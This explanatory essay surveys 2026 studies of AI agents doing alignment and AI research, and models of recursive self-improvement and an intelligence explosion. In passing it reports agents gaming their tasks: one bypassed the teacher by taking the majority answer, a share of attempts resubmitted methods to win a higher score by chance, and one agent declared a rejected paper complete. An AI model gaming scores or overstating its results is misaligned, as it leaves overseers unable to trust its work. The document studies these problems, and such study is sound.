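Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, which would cost $16,800 at METR's rate of $150 an hour. The agents therefore got a far better result for similar money. The comparison slightly favors the agents, because the researchers were tuning known methods while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit answers to the scoring server as often as they liked, so they may have chosen methods that happened to suit those test questions.

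Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that, on other tasks, the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, still double the human result. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding performance worse. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems, the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. Wen and colleagues suspect they applied the method badly. They also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of one dataset and one pair of models.

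People supplied the question, the data, the scoring, some working code and a vague starting direction for each agent, such as reweighting the training data. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much as the two researchers. Detailed instructions about how to work made the results worse. People also had to watch for cheating. In the mathematics version, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher.

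Anthropic suggests that a large volume of ideas might make up for a lack of research taste. An agent costs $22 an hour, so it can test ideas that an experienced researcher would dismiss, and several directions worked that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. But, as with AlphaEvolve, testing many ideas helps only if there is a good automatic scorer.

### Ideas from 28 researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each one, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find a training method that reduced it. Each attempt trained a small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it on three to five public tests. The score was a geometric mean, so a method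 got zero if it left even one test result unimproved. The program also rejected any model that had become significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. For all ten behaviours, the top method also improved the model on a test that the agents had never seen.

The team then paid 28 researchers to propose ideas for seven of the behaviours. Each researcher had published on the behaviour in question and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

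Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers, unlike the agents, never got to test their ideas and improve them. The agents' figure is also too high because it is the best of about 150 scores. Even if all 150 methods were equally good, with normally distributed measurement errors, the top score would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value. The human results do show that even specialists' first guesses are unreliable. For three of the seven behaviours, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's other abilities.

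The team also started 30 runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The human ideas made no difference, and Chen and colleagues conclude that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers. However, both groups began with a survey of the published literature, so human researchers had already given the agents a direction. In a single trial on sycophancy, removing the survey cut the improvement from 29.4% to 20.7%. About 98% of the agents' methods for sycophancy were versions of one approach, which built on a 2023 paper.

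In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% in an audit covering all ten behaviours. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This result is better evidence of practical value than the failed attempt with Sonnet 4, although the agent had optimised for the same kind of audit that was used to score the model.

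Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) report in *ScientistTwo* that a system built at Google Cloud beat the published result on 86 of 107 problems from recent papers at leading venues. Here too, people had already decided which questions were worth asking and how to measure the answers.

### Two questions from unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) test agents on research that has no score to optimize. They give an agent the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, then ask the researchers who wrote it to grade the agent's answer as a conference submission. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

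The two papers they used were submissions to NeurIPS, one of the top AI conferences. The question in the first was whether researchers can divide a language model's personality into traits, then measure and control those traits by changing the model's parameters. The problem in the second was how to build an alarm for TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. TabPFN can become inaccurate without warning when new data differ from the examples it started with. The alarm had to sound when accuracy fell, stay silent when changes were harmless, and work without access to the right answers.

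Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 through OpenClaw, a program that lets models from different companies act as agents. It had six days, $3,000 of model use, separate credit for graphics processors, and full internet access. It also had to submit its drafts to a second agent that saw only the finished paper, and to outside AI reviewing tools. The team intervened to fix a software bug, extend the original five-day deadline by a day, and ask for more readable writing.

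The authors rejected both papers. On a scale of one to six, the personality paper got a two and the TabPFN paper got a one. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who graded the personality paper, called its experiments and methods "bizarre". Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto objected that the TabPFN agent had tested a few signals inside the model, found that they didn't work, and wrongly concluded that no such signal could work. He knew from his own research that the agent was right about the signals it had tested.

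The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Most of the collaborators the team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. Africa and Nguyen were also impressed by the literature reviews and thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early approaches.

### How good hypotheses became bad papers

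The personality agent planned to explore three methods over about 42 hours. It got some basic positive results from the first, dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The TabPFN agent tried six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, relying on artificial changes to the data. It spent the remaining time, more than 100 hours, writing and revising a paper arguing that the task was impossible.

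The agents had plenty of warning that their papers were poor. Their own reviewers never once recommended acceptance, and raised many of the objections that Africa and Nguyen later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts. (Nam and colleagues cite ratings from the same tool as evidence that ScientistTwo's papers are better than the average accepted paper.)

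R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that the agents spent $1,130 and $1,235. One agent declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer had rejected the paper again. The agents also lost track of their instructions. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, which would have been enough for NeurIPS to reject them unread.

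So the agents gave up on ideas too soon and then held on to bad papers for too long. In both cases they misjudged how much a result proved. An idea may still be good after failing one small test, but a paper that gets ten bad reviews in a row is probably bad. Telling the agents to be more persistent would fix only the first mistake and might make the second worse.

The agents were at least honest in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, which found no significant cheating. They dropped attractive claims when their experiments contradicted them. In the study by Chen and colleagues, where agents had a score to maximise, 2.4% of 1,601 attempts involved cheating. Most of those agents had resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance.

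### How much two rejections prove

Most papers by people also get rejected. ICLR, another leading AI conference, accepted 32% of submissions in 2025. At that rate, two average papers would both be rejected 46% of the time. The written reviews and the agents' logs are therefore much better evidence than the verdicts, because they show what went wrong.

The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had his own answer to the question. In an informal aside, Africa complained that the agent's paper missed the point of his team's paper, which the agent had never seen. That complaint shows why bias is a concern, but his main criticisms don't depend on it. One is that the agent trained a model on text typical of a trait and then measured the trait by counting typical words, which is close to circular. Most of the AI reviewers, which had no rival paper to defend, also judged the drafts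 unfavorably.

A better set-up might also have helped. A bug in OpenClaw forced the TabPFN agent to restart 14 times and the personality agent five times, and the agents lost some of their working memory each time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that this mattered much, since the papers had the same faults despite the different number of restarts. To check, they repeated the TabPFN project with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in Codex, OpenAI's own agent program. The new agent improved on the first by finding a real dataset to work with, but its experiments were again too small, and it contributed nothing new.

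The agent in the second run also spent most of its $3,000 in just over two days, leaving little for writing the paper. Kirgis and colleagues count this as the same failure to manage resources, although the first agents had spent too little. The difference is partly due to the set-up, because the new program restarted the agent whenever it stopped with money and time remaining. The second run is therefore weaker evidence about budgeting, but it is good evidence that weak experiments were not specific to Opus 4.8 or OpenClaw.

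The agents had six days, compared with months for the original authors. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the agents didn't use the resources they had. Their reply is convincing for the Opus runs but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran out of money.

In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) call their findings tentative and plan to repeat the test with newer models. They acknowledge that their well-known position on recursive self-improvement could have influenced the research. The team could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model, on these questions because Anthropic limits what the model can do in advanced AI research.

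### Workshop papers and 936 agents

In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI used blind peer review to test its AI Scientist, a system that proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. Blind review keeps reviewers from knowing that an AI wrote the paper they are grading. According to The Brighter Side of News' *The AI Scientist takes a big step toward end-to-end automation*, the company submitted three papers to an ICLR workshop. One received scores of 6, 7 and 6 and would probably have been accepted, but Sakana withdrew it, as agreed in advance.

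The workshop's standard was much lower than that of NeurIPS. It accepted 70% of submissions, so it would have accepted about two of three average papers, and Sakana's researchers had picked their three from a larger number. They acknowledged that none was good enough for the main conference. Another company, Intology, reported that a main conference had accepted a paper by its system Zochi, but people had helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

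A much larger study appeared in November 2026. Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026) reports that 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for 12 weeks, and that the agents wrote 936 studies. People supplied the topics, hardware and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* reports that the agents' papers scored higher than recent human preprints for rigour and clarity, but lower for novelty and significance. About 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 20% of the agents' papers. Without human direction, the agents clustered around small models and slight variations on existing tests.

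The complaint about sample size largely doesn't apply to this study, but its novelty ratings are a weakness, because language models produced at least some of them from the text alone. The comparison may also be unfair to the agents, because researchers often abandon dull projects before writing them up, while these agents produced an average of one study each.

### Whether agents can learn research taste

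Research taste includes several skills, and agents already have some of them. They can propose sensible hypotheses and find faults in a finished paper. They are much worse at deciding how large a test an idea deserves, which criticisms are fatal, and when to start again. There is less evidence on how well they choose problems, because people chose the questions or broad topics in all these projects. The 936 agents had the most freedom, and they mostly chose small problems.

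Agents' lack of novelty may be partly a habit. When Chen and colleagues made agents submit only ideas that a language model rated as novel, the novelty score of the winning method for sycophancy rose from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for the human ideas. The new methods did as well or better on the tests the agents were optimising. In a separate audit, though, the novel method was much better for one behaviour and worse for another. Agents can evidently be original when required to, but they also need to judge when originality is useful.

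Some of the other failures look easy to fix, since ordinary software can enforce a page limit or ration a budget. The agents' judgement was harder to improve with better instructions. After early trials, Kirgis and colleagues told the agents to spend a minimum time exploring, but the agents still committed too soon. The team also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the set-up, but it drew sweeping conclusions from a single example, much as the agents had. Using more computation for reasoning did improve the papers, and newer Claude models did better in Anthropic's test of single next steps. Anthropic points out that models have acquired other skills that once seemed out of reach, such as explaining why a joke is funny.

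Kirgis and colleagues suggest training agents with reinforcement learning, using AI reviewers to supply the reward. This requires reviewers that can tell good papers from bad ones. Both papers in their study were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. A test of Sakana's automated reviewer provides better evidence. It predicted the conference's decisions with a balanced accuracy of 66% on 2025 papers that it could not have seen in training, compared with 50% for guessing. The Brighter Side of News reports that this is comparable to human reviewers, who often disagree.

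A company could also pay experts to grade the papers. If it ran 10,000 projects, each with $1,200 of model use and two days of expert grading at $150 an hour, it would spend $36 million, plus the cost of chips for the experiments. That is little compared with OpenAI's projected $9 billion for research and training compute in 2025. It would be harder to find 10,000 good unanswered questions and people who know them well enough to grade the answers.

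Even when experts grade an agent's work, training may reward errors. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated alignment research could look convincing while containing serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. If an agent's reward depends on its reviewers' approval, an error they miss gets the same reward as a correct result.

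## How long human engineers could remain indispensable

If training improves agents' judgement, agents will do more of the research, and better research should produce better agents. How long people stay indispensable depends partly on how strong this loop becomes. In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues made a rough attempt to measure it and found that it was not yet strong enough to keep AI progress speeding up by itself, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

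### How the feedback loop works

Their model uses elasticities to measure how strongly each step in the loop affects the next. The loop has to overcome diminishing returns, because researchers usually find the easiest improvements first. Suppose a team of fixed size adds the same amount to algorithmic efficiency every year. If efficiency starts at 1 and rises to 2, 3 and 4, its annual growth falls from 100% to 50% and then 33%. To keep doubling efficiency every year, the laboratory would have to double its research effort every year. Economists have found a similar pattern in industries from farming to semiconductors, where steady progress has taken more and more research.

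AI could supply the extra effort. A better algorithm yields a more capable model from the same training compute, and the more capable model does more of the research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, progress speeds up without more people or chips if

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research is the percentage by which 1% more research effort eventually raises algorithmic efficiency. It is 1 in the fixed-team example. Research effort here combines the work of people and agents with the compute for experiments.

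To see why the threshold is 1, suppose a laboratory permanently raises its research effort by 10% by hiring people. With a return of 1, efficiency ends up about 10% higher than it would have been. If the product of the three terms is 0.6, the better models then add another 6% to research effort and so to efficiency, then 3.6%, and so on. Each round is smaller than the last, but the total gain is still large, at about 25%, or two and a half times the gain from hiring alone. If the product is 1.2, the rounds grow from 10% to 12% to 14.4% with no further hiring, so the acceleration sustains itself.

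### Where the estimate of 0.6 comes from

The return to research equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so the return is ln(3)/ln(3), or 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which models gain about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). They assume that a gain in algorithmic efficiency helps as much as an equal gain in compute, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

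With these two values, the product exceeds 1 only if each extra ECI point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

Almost no direct evidence exists on whether it did, so Cunningham and colleagues use the survey in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them four times as productive. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than that model, and 4^(1/16) is about 1.09, so each point corresponds to a productivity gain of about 9%. Multiplying 0.09 by 6.5 gives about 0.6.

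The calculation combines figures for two different models, because the survey was about Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. The table shows how the product changes when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| Assumption | Product |
|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.6 |
| People's work is only a third of research effort | 0.2 |
| Efficiency grows 2.1 times a year instead of 3 | 0.4 |
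| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points | 1.1 |
| Efficiency grows 10 times a year instead of 3 | 1.2 |

The 0.6 figure may be too high, mainly because research needs chips as well as people. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that making people four times as productive does not make research four times as fast. They may also have set the return too high. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort now grows fivefold a year while efficiency still triples, the return is only about 0.7.

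The tenfold growth in the last row, which is Anson Ho's guess, is hard to reconcile with the index. At 6.5 points for each factor of e, it would add 15 points a year, and growth in training compute would add about 10 more, for a total of about 25. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows progress of 16.4 points a year and Epoch AI's estimate is 14, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Tripling efficiency would give a total of about 17, which fits much better. Tenfold growth would fit only if the response of capability were about 4 points rather than 6.5, and the product would then be about 0.7.

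The possibility that most of the gain came late is harder to dismiss. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response of research effort to be rising, because the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them twice as productive as Mythos 5 had. These estimates imply a product above 1 if the two models are less than about 4.5 ECI points apart, but they came from the informal polls that METR considers very weak evidence.

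Two of the economists behind the model, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration. That seems right. The 0.6 figure is useful mainly for showing what an AI company would have to measure, above all how much each new model adds to the company's research.

### Models of what follows full automation

Other researchers start from the point where AI can already do all AI research. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, imagine a company replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much research labour with the same chips. They expect software to improve only about 8 times as fast at first, with a range of 2 to 32, partly because experiments still need compute.

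After that, the time software takes to double changes at each step:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here r is the return to research once AI supplies all the labour, and p measures how well extra researchers can work in parallel. With p at 0.5, each doubling takes about 6% less time than the last if r is 1.2, and 9% more if r is 0.8. Davidson and Houlden put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They estimate a 60% chance that AI will make more than three years' progress in under a year, and a 20% chance of more than ten years' progress. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the specific numbers.

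Much of that speed does not depend on r. Davidson and Houlden assume that software accounted for half of recent progress, so software improving at a constant eight times its old pace would produce about four years' progress in one year.

Davidson and Houlden's figure of 1.2 is compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' 0.6, because the smaller figure describes laboratories where people still do much of the research. Davidson and Houlden assume that every improvement in software increases AI labour proportionally, and that the company never pauses for people to understand or check the results. They also assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute, but data from four laboratories support opposite conclusions about this elasticity.

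A more serious disagreement is over whether software can keep improving on a fixed stock of chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates that efficiency doubles about every six months, probably faster than research effort has grown. But if Gundlach and colleagues are right, some of that gain appeared only because training runs got larger. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concedes the point. If progress would be half as fast with training compute held constant, r would be half as large, and a median of 1.2 would become 0.6, which the essay accepts could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion.

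Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold, but pays more attention to what happens between a good idea and the next model:

R = χa / σ

Progress amplifies itself when R = aχ/σ is above 1. Here a measures how much an improvement in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity, χ is the share of that gain that remains after testing, integration and training, and σ measures how quickly further improvements get harder. If a is 3 and σ is 2, a company that keeps half the potential gain has an R of 0.75. If it improves its testing and review enough to keep 80%, R rises to 1.2. The company can therefore cross the threshold without a smarter model and with people still doing the review.

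Burtsev also shows that a company might not notice crossing the threshold, because the extra growth is tiny at first and looks like ordinary progress. Laboratories that learn from one another can cross it together even if none would alone. For example, if two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 and benefit from each other's improvements with a strength of 0.4, their combined figure is 1.1. A calibration based on one company could therefore miss an acceleration of the whole field. However, Burtsev has no measurements of a, χ or σ, so he cannot say how close the field is to the threshold.

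Acceleration may also be brief. Burtsev expects it to end when improvements become hard enough to find, at least until somebody discovers a new approach. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" because AI will improve some parts of training more than others. If two parts of a training run use equal compute and AI cuts the compute for one of them by a factor of 100, the whole run becomes only about twice as efficient, and further work on that part saves almost no compute.

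### Four events that can happen separately

AI might become able to do AI research, actually do it, make people unnecessary for progress, or set off a self-sustaining acceleration. These are separate events, but people often treat evidence for one as evidence for the others.

AI may not be used for engineering work even when it is able to do it. A law might require human researchers, or a company might not trust its agents. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August 2026, researchers used the model less, although it was as capable as before. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers still look for the first small improvements even though agents can find them as cheaply, presumably because the volunteers enjoy it.

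AI can also do much of the work while people remain necessary, as with the 26% of Anthropic's research that Claude leads under supervision. In CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, observes that researchers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next, which he calls a kind of recursive self-improvement. Self-improvement in this broad sense has involved people at every stage.

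AI progress might slow down even if it no longer needed people. For example, an automated laboratory with no engineers and a fixed stock of chips might take 6 months to double efficiency, 9 months to double it again and 13.5 months for the third doubling. Good overlooked this case in his 1965 argument.

The events can also happen in a different order. Self-sustaining acceleration, as Cunningham and colleagues define it, requires that the number of people does not grow, but it does not require that they leave. Progress at a laboratory with a constant staff of 1,000 might keep accelerating, yet stop if all of them left.

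People could stop being indispensable and still be extremely valuable. Forethought describes a point of parity, at which a company's AI systems alone would make as much progress as its human researchers alone. Because people and AI have different strengths, the two together might make ten times as much. If the researchers then left, progress would continue, but at a tenth of the speed.

### What could keep people necessary

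Research taste is currently the strongest candidate for what keeps human engineers indispensable. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. It also said that people were still central. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial* (2026) adds that part of the rise may reflect changes in which tasks researchers hand over. The pretraining researchers for GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one credited Codex with key insights. Researchers who worked on the later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited only people.

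One OpenAI researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and it can be hard to tell after a long conversation who thought of what. Forethought suggests that taste might take longer to automate than coding did, because companies have an enormous amount of code to train on but few records of good research judgement. They might have to record researchers' screens or build practice problems for most parts of the job. Researchers would then be needed as teachers, but only until the models had learnt enough from them.

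AI progress could depend on human-made data for longer. Once AI is better than the best experts, companies can no longer improve it by collecting better human examples. New methods would also come without anything like the millions of tutorials and programs that taught today's models about the Transformer. Forethought expects both problems to slow progress but not stop it from accelerating, because they would lengthen every step by about the same proportion. If successive steps would have taken 12, 8 and 5 months, making each one 50% longer gives 18, 12 and 7.5 months, so each step is still shorter than the last.

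The arithmetic is right, but it depends on the delay staying the same, and there is little evidence on that. Models can already learn beyond human examples where a program can check their answers, so the delay might be small in mathematics and coding and much larger in subjects where only an expert can judge the answers. Most of those experts would not be AI engineers; OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as training examples.

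Physical work may also keep human engineers indispensable. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* (2026), the computer scientist Peter Bentley dismisses the idea of AI that builds itself as "nonsense". He argues that such a system would have to improve its training and hardware and be tested in the real world. He is right that better software does not build chip factories or power stations. Local opposition also led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

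However, AI research depends less on physical experiments than medicine does, because most trials run on computers that companies already own. Forethought argues that software alone could bring large gains on existing chips. If that is wrong, the shortage of chips would hold back human researchers as well as AI agents. That shortage would make construction workers and chip makers essential without making a laboratory's engineers harder to replace.

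Supervision already takes more human time than it used to. OpenAI says documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77% from January to September 2026, through hiring and transfers from other research. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work an agent appears to have finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

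Whether progress depends on this supervision is less clear. A reckless company could stop checking whether its agents were safe and still build more capable models. It could not ignore mistakes in its research for long, because later work would build on them. People are needed to catch those mistakes until automated reviewers can, and the reviewers are improving.

The law could keep human engineers in AI research even if AI could do the work without them. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (2026). But a regulator or a company's board can retain control without any engineer designing experiments or writing code. A stricter law might also require human researchers, but it would work only where governments enforced it, and a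 country without such a law might move faster. Needing such a law to keep engineers involved would also suggest that AI could manage without them.

### Dates and the reasons behind them

Most forecasters have given dates for related events. They are easier to compare side by side.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | September 2026 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028, as a target |
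| Jack Clark | May 2026 | AI that could build its own successor autonomously | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| AI Futures | December 2025 | Automated coding, then superintelligence | The 2030s, then 2034 |
| Experts and superforecasters in a METR pilot study | August 2025 | Effective compute growing three times as fast by 2029 | 20% and 8% |
| 205 members of an expert panel | 2026 | Artificial general intelligence | Median of 2050 |
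| 2,778 AI researchers | 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 50% by 2047 |

OpenAI's date is a goal. *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (Chen, 2026) reported it when the company announced that it had met its previous goal. That announcement is a reason to take the new goal seriously, although OpenAI both defined the previous goal and judged whether it had met it. Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's June report, forecast what AI will be able to do, so he could be right even if every Anthropic engineer still has a job.

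In *AI 2027*, a scenario the research group AI Futures published in April 2025, AI first automates coding and then the rest of AI research. In December 2025 the group pushed its dates about three years later. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, said progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and gave his own estimate as around 2030, according to The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* (2026). The group updated its dates again during 2026.

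Burtsev cites the two large surveys and warns that they use different definitions. In the expert panel's answers, a quarter of the probability falls before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. Artificial general intelligence covers much more than AI research, so AI could automate its own development well before general intelligence arrives. But if that automation set off a fast intelligence explosion, general intelligence should follow soon afterwards. Someone who expects general intelligence in 2050 therefore probably thinks either that automated research is a long way off or that it will do little to speed up further progress.

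Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports on another survey, in which 23 of 25 experts thought automated research could set off an intelligence explosion. The group was small, and those who thought an explosion possible did not necessarily think it likely.

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, expects people and models to keep working together without explosive progress. In *Lossy self-improvement* (Interconnects, March 2026), he set three conditions for recursive self-improvement: models must keep producing better models, each must bring a bigger improvement than the last, and the process must not lose efficiency. He thinks friction will prevent this, because adding agents and compute also adds repetition and waste. Progress would then be closer to linear than exponential.

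The speedrun supports his point about repetition, since GPT-5.5 produced hundreds of variants from the same few settings. But his last condition is too strict. In Burtsev's formula, a process that loses half of every gain can still amplify itself if the remaining half is large enough. The straight line also depends on the measure, because a steady rise on the ECI would look linear even while the efficiency and compute behind it were multiplying every year.

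Lambert gave a better argument a year earlier, in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025). He described AI research as messy work that depends on looking through data, forming intuitions and sometimes betting on a large training run. He argued that making code faster or the loss lower is useful but doesn't give anyone the idea of building GPT-3. A reader replied that the *AI 2027* forecast already allows for this. It assumes that people without AI help would need about five years to get from automated coding to automated research, and that automated coders would make the work about five times faster, reducing the time to about one year. The reader himself expected the work to go three times faster, which would take about 20 months.

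So Lambert and his critic agree that automating code is not enough, but disagree about how long the rest will take. The experiments so far support Lambert's view of what agents can do today. Thickstun told CityNews that attempts to have models improve other models had brought minor gains but no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, replied that AI companies are now much closer to making such leaps. The contributions that OpenAI's researchers credited to Codex in November slightly support Aguirre's view.

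The original argument would be settled if AI progress continued after human engineers left, but none of the forecasts in the table gives a date for that. Clark's comes closest. However, a system that can build one successor might still fail to build the next if building the first used up the ideas its human designers had left behind.
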